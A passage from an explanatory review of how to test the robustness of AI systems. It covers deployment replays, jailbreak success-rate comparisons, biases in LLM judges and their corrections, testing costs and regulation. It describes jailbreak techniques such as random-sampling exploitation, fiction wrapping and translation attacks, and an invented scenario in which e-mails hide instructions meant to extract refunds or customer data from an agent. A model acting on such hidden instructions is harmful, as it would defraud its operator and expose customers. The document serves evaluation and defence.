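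The replays did better than OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in seven. A developer deciding whether to release a model would therefore learn more from the replays, especially about what is likely to get worse.

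OpenAI ran these tests on its own method. The team froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results. The tests left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. Even so, checking a forecast against later use gives much stronger evidence than most robustness tests do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announces that the company now uses the method in its safety reviews.

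Williams and colleagues also measured how much using older conversations had reduced the accuracy of the forecasts. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment as well as to the older ones. Most of the large errors remained with the newer conversations, which means they came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' queries between releases therefore had a limited effect on the forecasts here, but a release that gave users a major new ability could change their queries far more.

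Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses for OpenAI's internal coding agents. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only network services.

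Outside testers rarely have access to a company's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for OpenAI's newer models were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. For the six kinds of misconduct most closely connected with agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats may therefore be good enough for rough forecasts about chatbots, but not about agents.

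Replays also miss very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for that afterwards. For example, if 1% of conversations involve payments, the tester could make them half of the sample and count each failure among them as one fiftieth. This helps only if the tester knows which conversations are risky. It also doesn't help if the model has only just gained the ability to make payments, because the old conversations won't contain any.

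## When can two robustness scores be compared?

A deployer choosing between two models often has to rely on scores from two different tests. Researchers also compare success rates when they claim that a new attack or defence is better than an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that these comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

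Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. To conclude that the new treatment is better, the researchers have to assume that future patients will resemble those in the trial and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better", although side effects and price may matter too. If they had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the standard one, the comparison would be unfair however large the trial, because the two percentages would measure different things. Medical researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found its equivalent in widely cited studies of jailbreaks.

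### What a success rate estimates

Like a survival rate, an attack success rate is an estimate from a sample. It estimates the probability α that an attack achieves its goal, and the threat model has to define that probability by specifying:

- the success criterion *s*, which determines whether a response to a harmful request counts as a success for the attacker;
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often;
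- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's access, resources and number of tries.

For a system *L* that answers each request *P* once,

α = P(*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1), with *P* drawn from the distribution of goals.

In practice, the tester uses a list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two rates comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two probabilities be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that the prompts and the judge measure those probabilities accurately.

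Using the same test doesn't guarantee that two robustness scores are comparable. If one model saw the test questions during training, its score doesn't measure the same thing as the other model's. Different tests can also give comparable results. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French requires different prompts but the same definition of toxic speech.

The conditions also apply to classifiers. Worst-case scores from 100 and 1,000 variants per input estimate different quantities. Invalid variants distort a classifier's score much as a judge's mistakes distort an attack success rate.

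### The best of 392 answers against a single answer

Generation Exploitation is a jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Its inventors compared it with GCG, which uses a gradient search to find tokens to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B-Chat, an open model, they reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

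The 89% comes from sampling eight answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge marked only that one. The 31% comes from running GCG for 500 steps on each request and then sampling one answer. The 89% therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer does. If each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent answers would include at least one success 98% of the time.

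This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the strings that GCG produced over its 500 steps and counting a success if any of them worked.

Two scores may not be comparable even if they are reported under the same metric name. Published papers have used "Top-1" both for the share of goals on which at least one of the attacker's prompt templates works and for the success rate of the best single template. If an attacker has two templates, each of which works on a different half of the goals, the first figure is 100% and the second is 50%.

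*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting an attack's success rate only at its best settings. It proposes reporting the gap between the best rate and the average over all settings tried, and the share of prompts that produced an unsafe response under at least one setting. In the example with two templates, the best rate equals the average, but the attack achieves every goal with at least one of the templates.

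The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the number of answers allowed per request changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, using 50 requests. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 answers. When both could use up to five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The five-answer limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

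AttackBench avoided this problem for image attacks by giving each attack the same number of passes through the model. For jailbreaks, Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison showed that the same number of answers can still involve very different amounts of computing.

### Does a jailbreak do better than asking again?

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the Generation Exploitation experiment, sampling 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under every combination of settings. The success rate for a single answer was about 20% under nearly every combination. The rate for the best of 49 answers rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

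As a simplified example, suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and always refuses the other 80. The success rate is then 20% whether the attacker tries each request once or 49 times. At a high temperature, the model might instead have a 20% chance of complying with each request on each attempt. The expected success rate for a single attempt is still 20%, but 49 attempts per request would almost certainly succeed at least once on every request.

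Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 prompts, allowing about 50 tries per prompt. On Llama 2 7B-Chat, the best jailbreak succeeded 88% of the time and most of the others less than 60%. The baseline, one answer to each unmodified prompt, succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified prompt at a temperature of 2.0, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

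The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap between them is unreliable. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high and can produce garbled text that a judge might misread. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found the same effect at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. With one answer to each of 50 unmodified requests, the success rate on Llama 2 7B-Chat was zero. With 100 answers to each, the rate was 50% by a language model judge and about 42% by an informal human check.

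A study that gives an attack 50 tries should also give the unmodified request 50 tries, with the same settings and judge. The best jailbreak appears to add 57 points over a single try at the original request, but most of that gain may come from the extra tries. The attack might still be useful for finding weaknesses, but its 88% success rate is poor evidence that its wording helps.

### "Harmful" prompts that are harmless

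A high success rate for unmodified requests can also mean that the requests were harmless. The 160 prompts covered 16 kinds of content that AI companies prohibit, with ten prompts for each. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the unmodified prompts. One supposedly harmful prompt was a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and answering the other two would clearly not violate it. The clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused to answer it. Many of the others only asked whether the model *could* do something. For example, one asked whether it could generate policy proposals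 for a candidate, and Llama 3 asked for more information.

This is one group's reading of one category, and others may disagree about what counts as "borderline". It still undermines the earlier study's conclusion that attacks succeeded most often on political activities, with a rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned them.

Harmless prompts can also make the less safe model look safer. Suppose 40 of 100 test prompts are harmless, and every answer counts as a successful attack. Model A answers all 40 harmless prompts and refuses the 60 harmful ones, so its reported attack success rate is 40%. Model B answers 20 of the harmless prompts and 15 of the harmful ones, so its rate is 35%, even though it is the only model that answered any harmful prompts.

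Comparing scores across categories of harm has a similar problem. Attacks on a model may succeed more often for crime than for hate speech only because the crime prompts were easier. The comparison would be meaningful if the prompts in both categories came from real use, because the rates would then measure how often the model complies with each kind of request in practice.

### The same judge can favour one system

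Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that nearly all papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection rely on an automated judge for their success rates. Such a judge can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If each goal gets one answer, the expected success rate is

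expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% for each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported success rates still differ by 14 percentage points.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
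| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge makes equally many mistakes on both systems, but more of them are false successes on system B.

In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so the two judges ranked the models in opposite order.

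Attacks can also differ in how easily they mislead a judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model judge. Of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. The language model judge was not always the strictest, however. For another attack, DeepInception, it found a success rate of 37.3%, while a trained classifier found no successes on any of three models.

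*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels and found that the accuracy of four judges depended on the combination of attack and model. For instance, one judge correctly classified 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy across all answers, because people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals.

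Repeated tries make false positives inflate the score much more. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes and its mistakes are independent, it will report a success for 39.5% of goals after 50 tries, even if the attack never works. The formula for a single answer doesn't account for this. A tester who reports the best of 50 answers has to check the judge's verdicts on whole goals as well as on individual answers.

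### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can solve the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B. The correction comes from medical screening, which uses tests with known error rates to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges. The paper estimates the judge's error rates from a sample of answers labelled by people, and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test and the labelled sample.

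In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval shorter than ten points. That example is unusually favourable, because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If system B's labelled sample contains 100 successful and 100 failed attacks and the test is very large, their formula gives an interval of about nine points either side of 50%. If system A has its own sample of the same size, the difference between the two systems is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

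Estimating the judge's error rates on one system and using them for both might save testers work, but it can make the comparison less accurate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on new data as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is really a success. The two systems in the example don't meet that condition. With system A's error rates, system B's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, so the correction would widen a false gap of 14 points to 23.

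Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind when LLM judges marked exam answers from two real models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as correct or incorrect. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. In mathematics, the models were almost equal and the judge's error rates on them did not differ significantly, yet the same correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

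The problem in biology was partly that the judge marked Gemma's answers very poorly. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so small mistakes in the estimated error rates had large effects. Fiedler recommends publishing this difference for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or varies between models.

Fiedler got better results with a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels for each model:

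estimate = human rate on the labelled answers + λ · (judge's rate on the test − judge's rate on the labelled answers).

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less informative, so the estimate relies almost entirely on human labels when the judge is poor. No formula can fully make up for a poor judge and few human labels. In biology, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

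*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest rate to last place. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the judge missed, so it can still underrate an attack whose successes are hard to recognise.

### What the standards of 2026 require

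Newer guidance adopts some of these conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns evaluators that how they combine several attempts changes what the score measures. It also tells them to check automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference.

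But the guidance is wrong that using the same criteria and graders ensures that evaluators are comparing the outputs themselves, as the example with systems A and B shows. Evaluators need the judge's error rates for each system separately, because a representative sample that mixes answers from both systems might not reveal the problem.

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, describes a "resilience gap", the difference between a system's safety score on ordinary tests and its score under a standard set of jailbreaks. MLCommons also uses one judge for both scores, to isolate the effect of the attacks. But the attacks can also change how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both tests, and the judge recognises 90% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers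 in the ordinary test and 12% of the stranger safe answers that jailbreaks produce, the reported rates of unsafe answers are 10.8% and 19.8%. The system would appear to have a gap of nine points, although the attacks did not make it give unsafe answers more often.

A more precise success criterion can make judges more consistent. Huang et al. (2026) wrote scoring guidelines for each harmful question in *GuidedBench* and report that these reduced the variance between judges by at least 76.03%. A ranking is then less likely to depend on the choice of judge. But agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

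Chouldechova and colleagues don't require red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour, to produce comparable rates when its only purpose is to find examples.

Meeting the conditions for comparing rates takes a lot of work. Testers usually can't correct a published rate unless somebody kept detailed records, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends keeping every prompt and response in order, along with model versions, settings, failed calls and the judge's original scores, but doesn't claim to have all of these records for its own experiments. Labelling 200 answers for every combination of five models and eight attacks would take 8,000 human labels. A tester who can't collect that many can still publish each rate with the number of tries and the judge used, but shouldn't rank two systems on a 14-point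 gap, because a judge's mistakes alone can produce one that large.

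## What does it cost to run the protocol, and how can it be made practical?

RobTest's protocol uses 1,000 inputs, at least 100 variants of each, and seven perturbation degrees, so testing one kind of perturbation at one access level takes at least 700,000 predictions. Chen and colleagues cover eight kinds, but they test typing, look-alike and sound-alike changes separately for users and attackers, which makes 11 tests. All except the rebuilt sentences run at both access levels, for a total of 21 runs. These take at least 14.7 million predictions for one model on one dataset, or about 88 million for the paper's two models and three datasets.

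The score-based program also has to rank the words, which takes 21 extra predictions for a 20-word review, or only 21,000 for 1,000 such reviews. The greedy search adds more if it tries several candidate changes at each step.

### From three dollars to three million

Running this many predictions is practical for a small classifier. The smaller RoBERTa model has about 125 million parameters, so at two operations per parameter and token, it needs about 7.5 billion operations for a 30-token review. A graphics processor that performs 10 trillion operations a second would finish all 14.7 million predictions in about three hours.

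The cost is different for a current language model. The table uses assumed prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the language model, and $1 an hour for the graphics processor. The token counts are also assumed.

| System | Cost per run | One kind, one access level | All 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small RoBERTa model | far below a cent | $0.15 | $3 |
| Language model, 100 tokens in, 5 out | $0.001 | $700 | $14,700 |
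| The same, with 500 tokens of reasoning | $0.021 | $14,700 | $308,700 |
| Agent, 20,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $0.24 | $168,000 | $3.5 million |

At that price, running RobTest's full protocol on an agent is impractical. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) budgets $50 to $200 for a full run of a proposed agent benchmark, at the prices of the older GPT-4. At the table's price per agent run, that would buy about 200 to 830 runs.

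For the small classifier, annotation costs far more than computing. RobTest's three annotators each judged 50 variants for every combination of change and degree. With 54 combinations, that makes 8,100 judgments. At 20 seconds per judgment and $20 an hour, they take 45 hours and cost $900, which is 300 times the cost of the predictions.

### What a tester can cut

The number of variants is the easiest saving if the tester wants the average score. With *N* randomly chosen inputs and *m* random variants of each, the variance of the average score is

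(between-input variance)/*N* + (within-input variance)/(*N* · *m*).

The first variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the outcome varies among variants of the same input. Adding more variants per input shrinks only the second term. The table assumes variances of 0.04 and 0.05, and their sum of 0.09 is consistent with a model that scores 90% on average.

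| Inputs | Variants per input | Predictions | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.30 |

Going from 100 variants to ten saves 90% of the predictions and costs almost no precision. Ten thousand predictions are best spent on 10,000 different inputs, but each new input needs a label. If a labelled input costs *a* and a run costs *b*, the most economical number of variants is

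*m* = √[(*a*/*b*) · (within-input variance / between-input variance)].

If a label costs $0.50 and a run costs $0.001, this gives 25 variants per input. For the agent, which costs $0.24 a run, it gives one or two.

The tester can estimate the two variances from a pilot with a few variants of each input. The variance of the inputs' average scores overstates the between-input variance because it includes the within-input variance divided by *m*, so the tester has to subtract that part. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a more flexible method in a NIST publication, using a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and splits the variance into its sources. NIST illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

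The worst-case score doesn't allow the same saving, because its meaning depends on *m*. If half the inputs never fail and the other half fail on 2% of variants, the expected worst-case score is 56.6% with 100 variants and 90.9% with ten. A tester who needs the worst case over 100 variants can save predictions by stopping on each input at its first failure. An input that fails on 9% of its variants then takes about 11 predictions on average. Stopping early would distort the average score, though, since the number of variants tested would depend on the outcomes. To avoid this, the tester can run ten variants of every input, calculate the average from those, and continue to 100 only for inputs that haven't failed yet.

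Testers could also drop the high perturbation degrees. The four degrees from 0.3 to 0.6 account for 57% of RobTest's predictions but only 12.5% of the weight in its final score. At those degrees, the annotators rejected most of an attacker's typing errors but accepted nearly all the sound-alike spellings, so the tester should decide separately for each kind of change whether to drop them.

A pilot can also show which kinds of change are worth a full run. The smaller RoBERTa model's average score on changed word endings fell only from 95.1% at the lowest degree of change to 93.8% at the highest. A pilot with 100 inputs and ten variants of each has a standard error of about two points, which is precise enough to show that this kind of change does little harm on average. Another model may react differently, so each model needs its own pilot.

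With 1,000 inputs, ten variants, three degrees and only the 11 rule-based tests, the total falls from 14.7 million predictions to 330,000. The language model that answers with only a label would then cost $330 instead of $14,700. Some of the savings would be well spent on paying people to check the variants, because extra predictions can't correct for invalid variants.

### What the tools automate

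RobTest generates the variants, runs the model and produces a report with a page for each kind of change. Each page shows the curves and the figures for each degree of change, and a radar map compares the final scores across kinds. According to Chen and colleagues, the toolkit also includes instructions for choosing the kinds of change and the access level, and for reading the report.

The user still makes the important choices. thunlp's code page lists settings for the access level, kind of change, degree, metric and number of variants per sentence. By default, the program runs from a degree of 0.1 to 0.6, which leaves out 0.05, the degree with half the weight in the paper's final scores. A user therefore can't compare the final score of a default run with the published ones.

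Someone also has to read the report critically. Chen and colleagues conclude from the radar map that the smaller RoBERTa model often fails when users vary their sentence structure, and advise practitioners to improve its handling of syntax. But their annotators rejected most of the rebuilt sentences they checked, so many of these failures may be mistakes in the test. Model rankings can depend on the data. On film reviews, the larger RoBERTa model was more robust to an attacker's typing errors, but on toxic comments its rule-based final scores were slightly lower than the smaller model's (83.4 against 84.0 for the average, 39.3 against 40.5 for the worst case). Deployers therefore need to run the test on their own data.

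Talluri's framework, Auto-ART, tries to save computing by running two quick checks before the expensive attacks. One looks for gradient masking, which means that a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacking program without making the model robust. The other compares the model's internal representations of different classes:

RDI = (distance between classes − distance within classes) / distance between classes.

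If the classes are 10 units apart on average and the images within a class are 3 units apart, the index is 0.7. Talluri treats a higher value as a sign of robustness. Among ten image classifiers, the index ranked about 91% of pairs in the same order as a full set of attacks did. It took about 12 seconds to compute per model, compared with 360 seconds for the attacks.

Talluri also reports that the whole procedure is five to six times faster than the full attacks, taking 863 seconds instead of 5,420 on the largest type of model. These times are hard to reconcile, since the same set of attacks takes 5,420 seconds in this comparison and 360 in the other. Talluri chose the cut-off values using the same ten classifiers, which all sort small photographs. Talluri also says that the index is untested on language models, so a small pilot with real variants is the safer first check for text.

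The framework can also issue a pass or fail, and its settings show why people have to choose the metric themselves. One of its thresholds passes an agent if fewer than 5% of certain attacks succeed. At a rate just under 5%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. Another output is a security score:

0.4 · accuracy + 0.4 · (1 − mean attack success rate) + 0.2 · certified share,

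where the certified share is the proportion of inputs for which the tester has a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Without any guarantees, a filter with 95% accuracy that every attack defeats scores 0.38. So does a filter with 55% accuracy that withstands 40% of attacks. A forum would have very different reasons for rejecting each of them.

### Publish both curves

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) avoids this kind of compression. It advised the US Department of Defense to plot performance against perturbation size and to report results for both average and worst-case perturbations. It encourages the worst-case test even where an attack is unlikely, because the test may reveal weaknesses.

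They would also prefer the model that tolerates larger changes before its score drops below a required level, even if it does slightly worse on unaltered data. RobTest's figures allow this comparison. If a deployer requires an average score of 80% on film reviews with an attacker's typing errors, the smaller RoBERTa model drops below that at a degree of about 0.14 and the larger one at about 0.18 (both estimated from the nearest measured points). On the worst-case curve, both models are below 80% at the lowest degree tested.

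Brown and colleagues acknowledge that perturbed test sets cost money, and leave evaluators to weigh that cost against the insight gained. They also warn that once a developer has used a test set to adjust the model, it counts as training data, and a good score on it no longer predicts performance on new inputs. This warning applies directly to RobTest, which can also generate variants for training. Brown and colleagues recommend using a new test set for each evaluation, or giving the model to an independent evaluator who never shares the test data with the developer.

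### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness only of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article deals separately with the two groups that a robustness test imitates. One paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people. Another requires resilience against outsiders trying to manipulate the system, and lists adversarial examples among the weaknesses to address where appropriate.

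The article covers measurement in much less detail. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness metrics, and it specifies none. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Talluri sees a risk in the lack of a prescribed protocol, because the same model can look robust or vulnerable depending on the test.

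The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text of that law in June. The trade association Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses are in areas such as hiring and credit, so the list would usually not include a forum's filter or a shop's e-mail agent.

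European standards are supposed to fill in the technical detail, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes robustness specifications among the topics they have to cover. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding *Robustness guideline*, which names the draft prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, as the future basis for assessment. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows the quality-management standard for the Act as published, but the trustworthiness series, which includes that draft, as still under development. The plan for the series is also still changing. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a German standards page, work on a separate part about accuracy began only in August 2026.

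The American guidance is voluntary. NIST published its draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and describes the practices in it as preliminary. A second draft followed in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that this second draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The international guidance from NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, even though a program can run them.

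Companies that need a number of variants or a pass mark today therefore have to set their own.

### Illustration 1: a hate-speech filter

This protocol is an invented example. A forum uses a small classifier to block abusive posts and locks an account after five rejections. Its operators want to know how often ordinary typing errors cause wrong decisions and how much abuse a determined poster could get through.

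| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 recent posts chosen at random, plus 500 confirmed as abusive; labellers correct the typing errors in all of them | A random sample contains few abusive posts; see "Whose inputs should the test imitate?" |
| Perturbations | For users, typing errors at the forum's own rates. For attackers, misspellings, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, spaces inside words and added harmless text | The two groups change text in different ways; see the same section |
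| Access | Fixed rules for users. For attackers, one search that sees only the filter's verdicts and one that also sees its confidence scores | The first search imitates an outsider and the second looks for hidden weaknesses; see "How much access to the model should the test assume?" |
| Attempts | Five variants per post for users; up to 100 tries per abusive post in each attacker search | One person might open 20 accounts; see "How many attempts and how much computing should the tester allow?" |
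| Metrics | For users, the average score beside the accuracy on corrected posts, separately for harmless and abusive posts. For attackers, the share of abusive posts that get through within 1, 5, 20 and 100 tries | Blocking a harmless post and missing an abusive one do different harm |
| Validity check | Two people read 250 failures from the user test and the first successful variant from each attacker search | A variant counts only if both readers still consider it abusive |
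| Sample size | Standard error of about 0.5 points for harmless posts, and at most 2.2 points for each attacker search | Enough to notice a difference that would matter to the forum |
| Stopping rule | End a search on a post at its first confirmed success or after 100 tries | Later successes would not change the attacker metrics |

RobTest's results on toxic comments help explain two of these choices. The smaller RoBERTa model labelled 90.9% of the unaltered comments correctly. With attackers' sound-alike spellings at a degree of 0.05, its worst-case score was 42.1%. The dataset also contains harmless comments, and wrongly flagging one counts as a failure. An attacker gains nothing from such mistakes, so the attacker searches here use only abusive posts. With added text, the worst-case score was 88.9% when the search didn't use the model's confidence scores and 70.5% when it did, which is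 a good reason to run the second search.

The test needs at most 115,000 predictions, including one for each corrected post. The small classifier would finish them in under two minutes, and a language model that outputs only a label would cost about $115. People would need to make up to about 5,000 judgments to label 2,500 posts and check the failures, which would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. It would take longer if many of the first successes turn out to be invalid.

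### Illustration 2: an agent that reads customers' e-mail

In this second invented example, a shop's agent reads e-mail, looks up orders, sends replies and pays refunds. Honest customers phrase their requests in many ways, and a dishonest customer may hide instructions in a message to get a refund or someone else's address.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 400 recent e-mails, replayed in a copy of the shop's software; 150 attack scenarios, each pairing an ordinary e-mail with an attacker's goal | Real e-mails bring the customers' own mix of requests; see "Whose inputs should the test imitate?" |
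| Perturbations | Rewordings, typing errors and irrelevant remarks for customers; any text at all for attackers | Nobody requires an attacker to stay close to an original; see the same section |
| Access | Fixed rules for customers. The attacking program sees the agent's replies and actions and knows its safeguards | Attackers may rehearse on a copy, and secrets leak; see "How much access to the model should the test assume?" |
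| Attempts | One run of each original e-mail and of two altered versions. Up to 200 tries on each of 50 scenarios to prepare the attacks, then up to 100 on each of the other 100 | The shop expects ten attackers, each with ten e-mails before it blocks them; see "How many attempts and how much computing should the tester allow?" |
| Metrics | Share of requests completed correctly, with and without changes; share of scenarios broken after 1, 10 and 100 tries, for each goal | The goals differ greatly in the harm they do |
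| Validity check | A program looks for the refund or message in the shop's records; a person reads every reported attack success and 100 failed customer requests | The reworded e-mail must still ask for the same thing |
| Sample size | Standard error of about 1.3 points for altered customer requests; 100 attack scenarios | Each run is expensive, so more e-mails are worth more than more variants |
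| Stopping rule | End a scenario at its first confirmed success; postpone the release if any attack obtains another customer's data | One such leak is too many, whatever the rate |

The shop should also give the attacks ten tries per scenario with the safeguards switched off. Otherwise it can't tell whether a low success rate comes from the safeguards or from weak attacks.

At $0.24 a run, the customer test costs $288. Preparing the attacks costs up to $2,400, the attack test another $2,400, and the comparison without safeguards $240. The model that writes the attacks adds $1,260 if it uses six cents' worth of tokens per try. The total is at most about $6,600, not counting the cost of building the copy of the shop's software and paying the people who check the results.

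If no attack succeeds in any of the 100 scenarios, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that this attacking program would succeed in less than 3% of similar scenarios. If the scenarios are split evenly among five goals, the upper limit for each goal rises to about 14%. Giving half of the scenarios to the most damaging goal would lower its limit to about 6%.

The shop needs to repeat the test when it changes the model, the tools or the agent's standing instructions. It can start by replaying its saved successful attacks, one for each broken scenario, which costs at most $24. If an old attack still works, the shop can fix that weakness before paying for a new search. If none of them work, it still needs the new search, because attackers will also revise their e-mails.
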